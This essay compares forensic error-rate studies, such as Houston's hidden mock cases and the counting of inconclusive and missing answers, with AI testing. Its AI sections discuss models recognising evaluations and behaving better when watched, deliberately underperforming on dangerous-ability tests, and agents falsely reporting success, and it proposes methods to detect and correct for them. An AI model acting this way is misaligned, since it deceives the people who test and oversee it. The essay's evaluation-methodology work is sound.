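AI graders may share weaknesses because companies train them in similar ways. Keeman and Keeman suggest that training models to please users also makes them mistake empty reassurance for empathy when they grade. They cite MentalBench, separate research in which AI graders systematically inflated empathy scores. Averaging several graders would not correct an error they all make in the same direction.

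In a study of AI replies to people with psychosis, a jury of models agreed with human raters no better than its best member did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the best single model scored 0.75 and the jury 0.74. By comparison, if three graders were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time. Shared errors could explain why the jury did no better, but so could weak jurors, which is the explanation the researchers gave.

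Averaging scores can let a dangerous reply pass even when only one grader misses the problem. If two graders give the reply 1 out of 5 and a third gives it 5, the average is 2.3, which is enough if the passing score is 2. Testers can avoid this by having a person review every reply that any grader fails, but this produces more false alarms.

To find out how much adding another grader helps, testers can give both graders the same transcripts with known answers and count the mistakes they share. If each wrongly flags 12 of the 1,000 truthful reports and seven are the same, the pair's shared false-flag rate is 0.7%, far above the roughly 0.014% that multiplying their separate rates would give. A grader that fails on different cases, such as a person who can open the agent's files, may be a better addition than a more accurate one that fails on the same cases. Testers should also count shared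 successes. If a transcript needs two flags to count as a false report, and each grader independently catches 75% of false reports, together they will catch only 56%.

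## Testing people and models that can tell they are being tested

Examiners can notice that they are being tested even when the right answer is kept from them. They may then take more care than usual, or avoid any answer that could turn out to be wrong. This change in behaviour under observation, known as the Hawthorne effect, can distort most error-rate studies, because the participants know about them. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, a study of American examiners, explains that the law on human research subjects required that participants know they were being studied.

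Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police but operates independently of them, has mixed mock cases into its examiners' routine work. The examiners know about the programme, but not which cases are mock.

### How the laboratory builds a mock case

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. Staff in a quality division that does no casework invent a suspect with an online name generator, choose a street address from an online map and obtain a police case number from around the date of the supposed crime. For a firearms case, managers fire bullets and cartridge cases from guns that the police are about to destroy, from colleagues' own guns or from the laboratory's reference collection. If they use several guns, they can mark each item with ultraviolet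 ink, which the examiner cannot see, to record which gun fired it.

Staff then take the package to the police property room for a barcode. The request for analysis names a cooperating officer, and the quality division alerts that officer in case an examiner calls with a question. According to CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, the supervisors who assign the cases do not know which ones are tests, although the manager of the firearms section helps make the tests.

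Examiners spotted some of the tests anyway. The handwriting on the forms was neater than a police officer's, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. A fingerprint analyst found prints on a crowbar in places where nobody would normally hold one. A firearms examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

An examiner who correctly reports that a case is a mock receives a Starbucks gift card and has to explain what gave it away, which helps the staff disguise the next one. An examiner who wrongly reports a real case as a mock pays a dollar. Hundl and colleagues admit that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. But without it, examiners might not have reported the mock cases they spotted, and the laboratory would have counted those tests as blind.

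By the end of 2018 analysts had completed 901 cases in the programme and identified 51 as tests. Forty of the 901 were second checks that the examiners knew about. Excluding them, the detection rate was 51 in 861, or about 6%. It was 3 in 25 for firearms and 31 in 284 for seized drugs, but only 1 in 107 for fingerprint comparisons, and analysts spotted none of the 30 tests in forensic biology, digital forensics and audio or video. The true rates may be higher, because an examiner who suspects a test but stays silent to avoid risking a dollar leaves the same record as one who suspects nothing.

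### What the mock firearms cases showed

Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, reported on 51 mock cases that 11 examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. The examiners made 570 decisions. Twelve of these had no known answer, because staff had not marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off, and another 29 concerned fragments and other items that nobody could have matched. The rest came out as follows:

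| Known answer | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 | 119 | 0 | 386 |
| Different guns | 37 | 106 | 0 | 143 |

The examiners made no false matches and no false exclusions. This is encouraging, but they gave a definite answer on only 37 of the 143 pairs from different guns. If their true rate of false matches were 1 in 66, as in the Ames study, they would still have had a 57% chance of making none in 37 independent decisions. They also based every exclusion on a difference in class characteristics, which is much easier to judge than a difference in fine marks.

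Neuman and colleagues deliberately included hard comparisons, so the many inconclusive answers do not show how often examiners decline to decide in real cases. Each answer was the joint conclusion of two examiners, so the results measure the laboratory's performance rather than any one person's. By the end of 2018, examiners had recognized three of the firearms tests as tests, so Neuman and colleagues' description of the examiners as "truly blind" cannot be right for every case.

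### When examiners spotted the test

In 2025 the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including the laboratory's head, Peter Stout, published a comparison of the disguised tests that examiners had recognised with those they had not. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* reports that three of the 11 examiners had recognised mock samples, and that examiners who recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to call a comparison inconclusive. If this is a relative increase, it would raise an inconclusive rate of 40% to about 57%.

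A 2022 survey by Scurich and colleagues had already suggested this. Firearms examiners appeared to call about 20% of their real cases inconclusive, while the rate exceeded 50% in studies where examiners knew they were being tested. But the samples in those studies may have been harder than those in real cases. The Houston comparison is more informative because all the cases came from one laboratory and one programme.

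Examiners who know they are being tested can look more accurate by being more cautious. Suppose an examiner in ordinary casework would reach a decision on 80 of 100 non-matching pairs of bullets and falsely match four of them, an error rate of 5% among the decisions. In a known test, the same examiner declines to decide the 30 hardest of those 80 pairs, including three of the four they would have falsely matched. The examiner then makes one error in 50 decisions, a rate of 2%, without being any better at comparing bullets.

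The Houston data cannot show that awareness caused the caution, because nobody chose at random which tests the examiners would recognise. The three who recognised tests may already have been more cautious than their colleagues. The recognised cases may also have been unusual, though not necessarily in a way that exaggerates the effect. Fired evidence that looks "too clean", one of the clues examiners mentioned, is probably easier to compare than damaged evidence. A few large cases could also have swayed the result. In Neuman and colleagues' published data, two cases led by one examiner produced 50 of the 225 inconclusive answers.

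Stout told Undark that the programme was set up for quality control and that its results might not generalise to the 900 or so firearms examiners he estimates work in the United States. Max Guyll, a psychologist at Arizona State University, wrote that several issues prevent firm conclusions, but would not discuss them on the record. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, complained that the paper had quoted his testimony without important context. He also thought that setting one laboratory's tests beside national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". His second objection is a good reason not to use the Houston figure to adjust the results of national studies, but it does not affect the comparison between recognised and unrecognised tests within Houston.

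The editor of the journal that published the paper said the journal had opened an investigation in response to concerns, so readers should treat the 43.5% figure as provisional. Scurich said the criticisms he expected had little substance.

The Houston data suggest that examiners in open studies decline to decide more often than they otherwise would, which makes the resulting error rates hard to interpret. Itiel Dror, who ran the experiment with the Madrid story, drew a much stronger conclusion than Scurich's paper. In a letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, he wrote that the data refute "the validity of the entire enterprise of the black-box studies" conducted so far. The data do not support this. The 2022 results contained no wrong answers, so they could not show whether examiners make more mistakes when they are unaware of a test. A 1977 national study of laboratories, which Hundl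 and colleagues cite, did find more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on samples the laboratories knew to be tests, but it is old and did not concern firearms examiners.

Knowing about a test can also lead people to guess what the tester wants, instead of making them cautious. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a commercial proficiency test from 2023 in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the known gun. One bullet was easy to exclude. For the other three, 48% of the answers were inconclusive and 19% were false matches. Poorly marked bullets in some of the test kits probably contributed to the inconclusive answers. A committee of the examiners' professional association interviewed some of the people who had made false matches, and found that participants had assumed there must be a match somewhere.

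### Measuring whether a model can tell

If an AI model can tell when it is being tested, testers need to know how often it does so and how its behaviour then changes. The Houston programme suggests how to approach both questions, though applying it to AI is an inference.

Testers can measure recognition by showing the model a mixture of tests and real tasks and asking it which are which. Suppose it labels 80 of 100 tests as tests, but also labels 30 of 100 real tasks as tests. Its sensitivity is 80% and its false positive rate is 30%, so it can tell them apart, but not reliably. Testers who used only the 100 tests would not know whether the model had recognised them or would call anything a test. The Houston figures have this gap because Hundl and colleagues do not report how many real cases examiners mistook for tests.

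A model that can tell tests from real tasks when asked may not consider the question while it is working, so testers can also look at what it writes during an ordinary test. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a remark such as "this seems to be an evaluation" is evidence that the model recognized the test. The number of such remarks is a minimum count of recognized tests, like the number of gift cards in Houston, because a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them. A remark also does not prove that the suspicion affected what the model did next.

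The quality staff in Houston learned a lot by asking examiners how they had recognized a test. AI testers can ask a model the same question, but its explanation may be wrong. A better check is to change the detail the model cites, rerun the test with a fresh copy of the model, and see whether it recognizes the test less often.

### Changing what a model believes about a test

Unlike the Houston laboratory, AI testers can assign the belief at random. In the invented transcript example, they could give the agent 1,000 chores that it cannot complete because a file is missing. For each chore, a coin toss would determine whether a note describes it as a customer's request or as part of an evaluation. Suppose the agent falsely reports success in 6% of the chores with the customer note and 2% of those with the evaluation note. With about 500 chores in each group, that is roughly 30 false reports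 against 10, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The chores cannot explain the difference either, because the testers assigned the notes by coin toss.

The notes might still affect the agent in ways unrelated to testing. For example, if the customer note mentions an urgent deadline, the agent may cut corners because of the deadline. The two notes should therefore be as similar as possible, and a third group of chores with no note would show how the agent behaves by default.

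The harder problem is that the model may not believe the note. A message insisting that a task is real could make it more suspicious. If the two groups behave alike, the model may not care whether it is in a test, or it may have ignored both notes. Testers can separate these explanations by asking the model, at the end of each run, to estimate the probability that the task was real. If the answers hardly differ between the groups, the notes failed to change the model's belief, and the similar behaviour is little evidence that the model doesn't care about being tested.

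Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can try more directly to change its belief about whether it is being tested, by adjusting the internal activity that seems to represent the idea of a test. The adjustment may also disturb other things, such as the model's ability to do the task, so they need to check that an arbitrary adjustment of the same size does not have the same effect.

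### Caution, good behaviour and hidden ability

The distortion seen in Houston was at least detectable, because examiners who grow cautious give more inconclusive answers, which anyone can count. Some AI models may similarly refuse more requests when they suspect a test, and testers can count those refusals too.

Two other reactions would be much harder to detect. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour might behave better than it does in ordinary use. If the agent reports honestly only when it suspects that someone is checking, its test transcripts will look like those of an honest agent. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model might deliberately do worse than it can, which would look the same as a real failure. Although one raises the score and the other lowers it, both reactions make the model appear safer than it is. A developer who wants to release the model therefore has little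 reason to question either result.

Testers who suspect hidden ability can train the model briefly on similar tasks and test it again. Kane and colleagues found that models with a hidden behaviour picked it up faster in brief training than models without it, and a hidden ability might resurface this way too. A sudden jump in the score would be a warning sign but not proof that the model had held back, because the model might have quickly learned the skill or just the format of the answers. If the score stays low, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have been too weak to bring it out.

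### Making tests more realistic

The most obvious remedy is to remove the clues. In an AI test, the equivalents of neat handwriting might be files with placeholder names, customers who never make typing errors, or a folder containing only the documents needed for the task. In the transcript example, an agent that finds one file after another missing might well infer that somebody removed them on purpose. Testers could mix the impossible tasks with many ordinary ones and copy the untidiness of real offices.

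This work takes a lot of staff time. Five people helped to run the programme in Houston, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff for it. The materials were cheap. The mock firearms cases cost almost nothing, while the laboratory spent more than $2,000 a year on commercial firearms tests.

Realism can also make it harder to keep track of the right answer. Houston's laboratory had to hide the marks that recorded which gun fired a bullet from its examiners, and when the ink rubbed off, the laboratory lost the answer. AI testers have an easier job because a program can keep the answers on a computer that the agent cannot reach.

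A more realistic test can show that a model no longer reacts to the clues testers have found and removed, but not that no clues remain. The Houston staff discovered some of the clues in their own tests only because examiners pointed them out, and a later model may notice clues that the present one misses. Testers therefore need to measure how well each new model recognizes tests, even if the tasks are the same.

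### Mixing tests into real use

The Houston laboratory made its test samples realistic and sent them through the same channels as real evidence. It aims for mock cases to make up about 5% of each section's work. An AI company could similarly send invented requests through its ordinary service, so the agent has the same instructions, tools and workload as it does with customers.

Such tests also check the whole process. In one of Houston's mock drug cases, an analyst and a supervisor both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination. The laboratory responded by adding another check. A proficiency test sent to a single analyst would probably have missed this problem. Similarly, a test of an AI model in isolation would miss a fault in the software that passes customers' requests to it.

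Tests inside a live system can affect outsiders. The Houston police normally enter cartridge cases in a national database that links guns to crimes, so the laboratory had to keep its mock evidence out of the database while packaging it as if it had been entered. An AI agent that can send email, make payments or report a crime could do real damage during an invented task. Testers would have to block those actions or redirect them to harmless copies of the services, and the agent might notice. This method is therefore best suited to ordinary tasks such as office chores, and least suited to tests of dangerous abilities.

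It also needs many test cases to detect rare failures. If an agent writes 10,000 reports a month and 5% of them answer mock requests, testers will have 500 results with known answers. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that they will see no failures that month. They could wait longer or send more requests, but this would take more computing power and staff time. A firearms section that completes one mock case a month is much less able to do this.

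Examiners who believe that any case could be a test may take more care with all of them. That is good for the laboratory, but an error rate measured under these conditions may not apply to a laboratory that doesn't use hidden tests. Similarly, a model that suspects hidden tests everywhere may behave well everywhere. Its results would be evidence of how it behaves in the service as it runs now, but not of what it would do if the tests stopped or if it learned to recognise them.

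### Reviewing real use while protecting privacy

Testers can avoid the problem of a recognisable test by counting the false reports in a random sample of transcripts from the model's past work for real customers. The model may have wrongly believed that some of these tasks were tests, but such mistakes are part of its ordinary behaviour, so those transcripts belong in the sample.

As in forensic casework, the correct answer isn't known beforehand. A program can often determine it, for example by checking whether the agent actually updated a spreadsheet, but not if the customer has since changed the file.

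Customers' transcripts may contain medical details or business secrets. A company can ask for permission, remove names before anyone reads the text, limit who has access, or have a program check the files and release only the totals. Each of these precautions also removes information. For example, a grader who sees a transcript without names may not be able to tell whether the agent sent a document to the right person.

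Customers who refuse permission may also differ from those who agree. Suppose 70% agree and the agent makes false reports in 1% of their tasks, while the rate for the other 30% is 5%. The rate in the sample will be 1%, but the overall rate is 2.2%. Those who refuse will probably include law firms and hospitals, where mistakes may matter most.

A review of real use can therefore show how often certain failures occurred among the sampled customers, but not what would have happened in situations that never arose. Because the review starts only after the company has released the model, it is too late for dangers that must be ruled out before release.

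### Correcting the score for awareness

If testers know how much awareness changes a model's behaviour, they could try to correct for it. Suppose the agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and would otherwise have made false reports equally often in the tests it recognises and those it does not. Then

rate in unrecognised conditions = observed rate / (1 − share of tests recognised)

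If the agent makes four false reports in 200 chores, the observed rate is 2%. If it recognised 60% of the chores as tests, the corrected rate is 5%, and if it recognised 90%, the corrected rate is 20%. Counting the agent's written remarks gives only a minimum for the share it recognised, so the true correction could be much larger than the one testers calculate.

Its size may also depend on the circumstances. Researchers have measured the Hawthorne effect in hospitals by having trained observers record how often staff clean their hands, some openly and some covertly. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reported that the rate was 24 percentage points higher overall under open observation, but the difference varied with people's occupations and where they were. Earlier studies had found differences of 7 to 34 points. If open observers recorded a rate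 of 80% on a ward, the estimate of the true rate could therefore be anywhere from 46% to 73%, depending on which study's difference was subtracted.

A correction for an AI agent's test awareness that was measured on office chores may be just as unreliable for medical records, or for the next version of the agent. It is more useful for showing how far the result could be wrong than for producing a single adjusted score. For example, testers might report that the misbehaviour rate is 2% if awareness has no effect, and 20% if the agent recognised nine in ten tests and behaved perfectly in those.

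Scoring only the tests that the agent didn't recognise could overstate its honesty, because the tasks that give it the most reason to lie may also be the easiest to recognise as tests. Testers can publish results for both the recognised and unrecognised tests and describe how the tasks differed.

No such formula can help when the observed rate is zero, because zero divided by any share is still zero. An agent that makes no false reports in 200 chores may be honest, or it may have recognised that every tempting chore was a test. To distinguish these cases, testers need tempting chores that the agent mistakes for real work.

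## Counting undecided, refused and missing results

In Houston, examiners who recognised that they were being tested seemed to answer "inconclusive" more often. The effect on their measured error rate depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. Researchers have argued about this for years, and the choice can change an error rate more than thirtyfold.

### One set of answers, three error rates

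In the Ames study, the fully open test of 218 firearms examiners, 2,178 comparisons involved a gun that had not fired the cartridge case. Examiners correctly eliminated the gun 1,421 times, falsely matched it 22 times and called the other 735 comparisons inconclusive. Those counts support three different "false positive rates":

| How the 735 inconclusives count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
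| As correct answers | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Not at all | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| As errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Each figure measures something different. If the police hand over the wrong gun, an examiner like those in the study will falsely match it about 1.0% of the time and fail to rule it out 34.8% of the time. Of the decisions the examiner does reach about wrong guns, 1.5% will be false matches. Quoting one of these figures as "the error rate" is misleading without saying which it is.

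PCAST chose the 1.5%, reasoning that evidence against a defendant usually rests on a definite conclusion. It imagined testing a method 1,000 times and getting 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct answers. Dividing the false positives by all 1,000 tests gives an error rate of 1%, even though every definite answer was wrong.

Something similar has happened with real examiners. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, reanalysed the bullet comparisons from *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, a later study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory with 173 volunteers. One group of these examiners never eliminated a gun based on fine marks. On pairs of bullets from different guns, their false positive rate was 0.4% with inconclusives in the denominator and 100% without them, because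 their only definite answers were false matches.

The 100% is a poor guide to how often these examiners implicate the wrong gun. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, forbid eliminations based on fine marks unless the examiner has a gun of the same make and model available. (FBI employees could not take part in the study, but other participants may have worked under similar rules.) Other examiners avoid such eliminations by choice. The Bullet Black Box Working Group reports that 18 of the 49 participants in its study never excluded a bullet from the same make and model of gun, although their employers allowed it. PCAST's formula can therefore also mislead when examiners rarely give one of the two definite answers.

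The choice matters less for fingerprints. Adding the inconclusives to the denominator changes the rate from 1 in 604 to 1 in 681 in the FBI's 2011 study, and from 1 in 24 to 1 in 33 in the Miami-Dade study.

### Is an inconclusive answer an error?

Collaborative Testing Services, a company that sells proficiency tests to laboratories, counted inconclusive results as errors until about 1998. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) says that high error rates in firearms tests seem to have been part of the reason for the change. Most researchers since then have included inconclusives in the total but not counted them as errors, which gives the lowest error rate of any way of counting them.

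In a study that set off a typical dispute, handwriting experts wrongly attributed two samples to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, a rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this in effect counted 547 inconclusives as correct, and that the rate without them was 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had not counted inconclusives as correct when calculating how often the experts were right, and that they had also published the rate Kukucka wanted. That is a fair defence of the full paper, but someone who hears only "3.1%" in court can't tell that the 3,713 decisions include inconclusives.

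The best argument that an inconclusive answer is never an error is that it asserts nothing about where the sample came from. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) defends such answers with decision theory, which weighs each possible action by its likely consequences. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an examiner is 90% sure that two prints match, a false match would do 100 units of harm, and an inconclusive answer would do 5. Declaring a match then has an expected harm of 10 (10% of 100), so the examiner should answer "inconclusive", even though the prints probably match.

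Declining is sometimes right, but researchers still need to consider how often examiners do it. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, point out that a method that always returned "inconclusive" would have no false positives or false negatives but would be useless. According to *How to make better forensic decisions*, examiners declare a match above one threshold of similarity and an elimination below a lower one, and call everything in between inconclusive. An examiner who moves the thresholds further apart makes fewer errors but also gives fewer answers. The working group saw this among its participants. Most of those who made no errors also gave fewer correct answers and more inconclusive ones than average. In the later FBI and Ames study, according to *A call for open science in forensics*, examiners called well over 40%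 of all comparisons inconclusive.

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich proposed in 2020 that an inconclusive result should count as an error when the evidence was good enough for a decision. In Swofford and colleagues' summary, either a panel of independent experts or the majority of a study's participants would decide which comparisons met that standard. This would stop examiners from using the category to avoid difficult decisions. But there is no independently known answer to whether evidence is good enough, only the opinion of other examiners. If the panel calls a comparison undecidable, an unusually skilled examiner who correctly identifies the gun could be marked wrong.

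To keep what is useful in the proposal, Swofford and colleagues suggest separating whether an answer is correct, which depends on the true source, from whether it is appropriate, which depends on whether the examiner followed the method. Suppose a laboratory's rules tell examiners to declare a match if and only if they find at least eight clear matching features. An examiner who finds ten and answers "inconclusive" has broken the rules but has not said anything false. An examiner who finds six and declares a match has also broken the rules, even if the match is real. The distinction is sensible, but it needs written criteria, because a reviewer cannot check an answer against a standard like the firearms examiners' "sufficient agreement".

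For accuracy, they want researchers to publish how often examiners gave each answer for each kind of pair. Two of their hypothetical methods show why two error rates aren't enough:

| Method and type of pair | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| First method, different sources | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Second method, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
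| Second method, different sources | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Both methods have false positive and false negative rates of 1%. But the first method is four times as likely to give an inconclusive result when the samples have different sources as when they share one, while the second is four times as likely to give one when the samples share a source.

Real disciplines differ in the same way. Luby and Kadane found that examiners in the FBI's fingerprint study were 2.2 times as likely to give no definite answer when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers. In the bullet study, examiners were only a third as likely to do so when the bullets came from the same gun. A prosecutor who tells a jury that the bullet comparison was inconclusive, so the defendant's gun remains a possibility, may be presenting evidence that favours the defendant.

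### Separating the examiner from the evidence

Luby and Kadane think all these positions go wrong by treating every inconclusive alike. They imagine eight examiners who each judge four items, with a quarter of the answers inconclusive. If two examiners call everything inconclusive and the other six always decide, the cause lies with those two people. If all eight decline on one item and decide on the rest, the cause is the item. To divide the blame in a real study, they calculate

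examiners' share = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

Examiner variance is how much the proportion of inconclusives differs between examiners, and item variance is how much it differs between items. The share is 1 in the case of the two reluctant examiners and 0 in the case of the one bad item.

Examiners in real studies do not all see the same items, so Luby and Kadane also fitted a model that test designers use for school examinations:

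chance of a definite answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + ζ))

Here θ is the examiner's tendency to decide and ζ is the item's tendency to get a decision. They then counted the examiners' share of the inconclusives as failures. For pairs from different sources, the results were as follows:

| Study | False positives, all answers in the denominator | Examiners' share of inconclusives | "Failure rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
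| Fingerprints | 0.1% | 20% | 4.2% |
| Bullets, examiners who made eliminations from fine marks | 0.8% | 87% | 50.7% |

Nearly all of the failures in the 50.7% are eliminations that a firearms examiner might have made but didn't, which is why Luby and Kadane avoid calling them false positives. The figure does not mean that examiners implicate the wrong gun half the time.

Their method also measures disagreement, not mistakes. If every examiner were equally reluctant to decide, the formula would attribute the undecided answers entirely to the items. Researchers could also shrink the examiners' share by adding some very clear prints and some unusable smudges, which would raise the item variance without changing how examiners behave. The choice of calculation matters a great deal here too. For the group that never eliminated a gun from fine marks, the failure rate was 26% with the simple formula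 and 99.5% with the model. The firmer finding is that fingerprint examiners mostly declined to decide on the same items, while firearms examiners disagreed widely about when to decide.

Changing the test could settle more than any formula for counting inconclusive answers. Luby and Kadane single out a 2020 study by Mattijssen and colleagues, who made examiners choose "same source" or "different source" for every item, then asked whether they would have called it inconclusive in casework. Researchers can then count how many of the answers that examiners would have withheld were wrong. With an AI grader, this takes one extra question per transcript.

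### Why missed matches got less attention

Most of this argument has been about false positives. In *The Neglected Error*, Cuellar (2025) suggests that this focus comes from the old legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Cuellar found that only 45% of 28 validity studies of firearms comparison reported both false positive and false negative rates. PCAST was aware of the problem, but its table of firearms results lists only false positives.

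The later FBI and Ames study estimated a false-negative rate of 2.87% for bullets, compared with a false-positive rate of 0.66%. False negatives can harm innocent people as well as the prosecution. Suppose the police are sure that one of three guns fired a bullet, and an examiner wrongly eliminates the right gun and correctly eliminates one of the others. Suspicion then falls on the owner of the third gun, even though no one has declared a match.

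Inconclusive results make sensitivity easy to misread. PCAST explains that a sensitivity of 90% means a false negative rate of 10%, which is true only if examiners must always decide. It then gives the sensitivity in the FBI's fingerprint study as 92.5%. This figure is 100% minus the 7.5% of same-finger pairs that examiners wrongly excluded, so it includes every inconclusive as a correct match. Luby and Kadane's figures for the same study imply that examiners correctly matched only about 45% of same-finger pairs, even after setting aside the prints the examiners considered worthless. PCAST had insisted on leaving inconclusives out of the false positive rate, but here it seems to have counted them as successes without noticing.

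In AI safety, false negatives, the error neglected in forensics, are often worse than false positives (this is an inference, since Cuellar writes only about firearms). A test for a dangerous ability produces a false negative when the model has the ability and the test misses it. A developer who followed the forensic habit of reporting only false positives would leave out the false negative rate, which is the number people outside the company most need.

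### Examiners who never answered

An inconclusive is a recorded answer, but some answers are missing altogether. Khan and Carriquiry looked at the people who did not take part and the items that participants left blank.

Every black-box study known to Khan and Carriquiry relied on volunteers. The later FBI and Ames study also required participants to belong to the examiners' professional association and to work for an accredited public laboratory in the United States. Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts in a legal database of witnesses, and only 38% were both current members and public employees. They acknowledge that those 60 are not a representative sample either. But courts also hear from private examiners, and examiners outside accredited laboratories may never have had to pass a proficiency test.

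The absence of a few participants can greatly change an error rate. In the original Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false positives. If those five had not taken part, the false positive rate among definite answers would have been about 0.14% instead of 1.5%.

Many who do volunteer never finish. Khan and Carriquiry calculated, partly from incomplete information, how many enrolled examiners answered nothing and how many items the others left blank:

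| Study | Enrolled examiners who answered nothing | Items left blank by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| FBI fingerprints | 33.5% | 0.2% |
| Ames cartridge cases | 23.2% | 0.06% |
| FBI and Ames bullets | At least 32.4% | 35.6% |
| Palm prints | 31.1% | 27.5% |
| Footwear | 33.0% | 9.6% |

Gaps do little harm to an average if they fall at random. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 comparisons of samples from different sources, and examiners would make 30 false matches if they answered them all, a rate of 3%. They leave 200 blank:

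| Would-be errors among the 200 blanks | Errors that researchers see | Rate in the 800 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6, as expected if the gaps are random | 24 | 3.0% |
| 20, because examiners skip hard items | 10 | 1.25% |
| None | 30 | 3.75% |

Researchers who see 10 errors in 800 answers and 200 blanks cannot tell from those numbers alone whether the blanks were random, but they can calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates. The rate is 1% if none of the blanks would have been errors and 21% if all of them would have been. Luby and Kadane mention that US guidance on diagnostic tests treats inconclusive results in much the same way, counting them first as correct and then as incorrect to get a lower and an upper limit.

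There is some evidence that missing results in forensic studies are not random. In the palm-print study, examiners from outside the United States made half of the false positives, though they were only 18% of the active participants. They made up 19% of the examiners whose background Khan and Carriquiry could check, but 29% of those who left more than half their items blank. A share that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern, but examiners with two other traits linked to errors did not. I consider this evidence only suggestive, since many of the examiners from outside the United States may also be the ones from unaccredited laboratories.

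Khan and Carriquiry also simulated how bad the effect could be. They assumed that examiners in a study like the FBI and Ames one left about 18% of all items blank, including 87% of the comparisons they would have got wrong. The error rate on the answered items was 0.7%, the same as the published rate, but it was 3.6% when every item was answered. They do not claim that this happened, and the data that the FBI and Ames researchers later released do not fit the simulation, because every false positive came from an examiner who had left nothing blank. The 3.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of the true rate, but the simulation shows that a study could publish the same 0.7% even if the true rate were several times higher.

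### Refusals, timeouts and crashes in AI tests

AI test results also have gaps. The following parallels are inferences, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose testers ask a model 100 questions about dangerous biology. It refuses 60, answers 40 and gets 36 right. Its score is 36% of all the questions, or 90% of those it answered. The 36% figure is the relevant one for a claim about what ordinary users will get from the model. For a claim about what the model knows, the refusals are missing data, and the true score could lie anywhere from 36% to 96%. A developer who reported 36% as the model's knowledge would be counting refusals as ignorance, and someone who found a way around the refusals might get many more correct answers. Testers can narrow the range by testing a version of the model that has not learned to refuse. They should not assume that 90% applies to all the questions, because the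 model may have refused the hardest ones.

Suppose an agent attempts 200 programming tasks. It solves 120, fails 40 and runs out of time on 30, and the other 10 runs crash. The success rate is 60% of all runs, 63% without the crashes, and 75% without the crashes and timeouts. Long tasks are more likely to time out and are probably harder, so dropping the timeouts resembles letting examiners skip the difficult prints. A timeout counts as a failure if the claim is that the agent can do such work within an hour. But testers who want to show that an agent cannot carry out a cyberattack should give the timed-out runs more time, because the agent might have succeeded with it.

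Testers need to identify what caused each crash. A power cut in the data centre has nothing to do with the agent, but an agent can also crash its own run by filling the disk with useless files. Before the test, testers can write a rule for telling these cases apart, then have it applied by someone who doesn't know whether the run was going well.

Repeating runs can distort a score even more than dropping them. Suppose an agent files a false report in 4% of chores, and each time the testers suspect a glitch, run the chore again and keep only the second result. If the attempts are independent, the recorded rate falls to 4% of 4%, or 0.16%. In a test of ability, an agent that succeeds half the time will score 75% if the testers repeat each failure once. Some repeats are reasonable, such as the retries Bean and colleagues suggested for models that get only the format of an answer wrong. The reason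 for a repeat must apply equally to good and bad results, and the testers should keep and report the first result.

AI testers have less excuse for missing results than forensic researchers, who cannot force a police examiner to finish comparing a set of test bullets. Testers can usually restart a crashed run, and their software can log every attempt. But AI testing has a problem similar to the volunteer problem in forensic studies, because developers often choose which models outsiders may test and which results to publish. Human graders may also skip the most confusing transcripts, just as examiners may skip the hardest prints.

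### The undecided transcripts

In the transcript example, the grader left 200 of the 1,000 truthful reports and 30 of the 200 false ones undecided. The testers can describe its performance in at least four ways:

| An undecided transcript counts as | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 12 / 1,000 = 1.2% | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| Nothing (left out) | 12 / 800 = 1.5% | 150 / 170 = 88% |
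| Wrong | 212 / 1,000 = 21.2% | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| Flagged | 212 / 1,000 = 21.2% | 180 / 200 = 90% |

A company could make its grader look better by reporting the 1.2% from the top row and the 88% from the next, and both numbers would be arithmetically correct. The honest choice depends on what happens to undecided transcripts in practice. If nobody looks at them again, the top row applies, and a quarter of the false reports get through. If each one blocks the agent's work until somebody investigates, the bottom row applies, and about one truthful report in five causes a delay. If a person rereads them, the result depends on that person's accuracy, which the testers also need to measure.

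Leaving out undecided transcripts also rewards a grader for not deciding. Suppose the testers tell the grader to be more careful, and it moves six of its 12 wrong flags and 50 of its 150 right ones to "undecided". Among decided transcripts, the false positive rate halves to 0.8% and sensitivity falls only from 88% to 83%. But the grader now catches 100 of the 200 false reports, down from 150.

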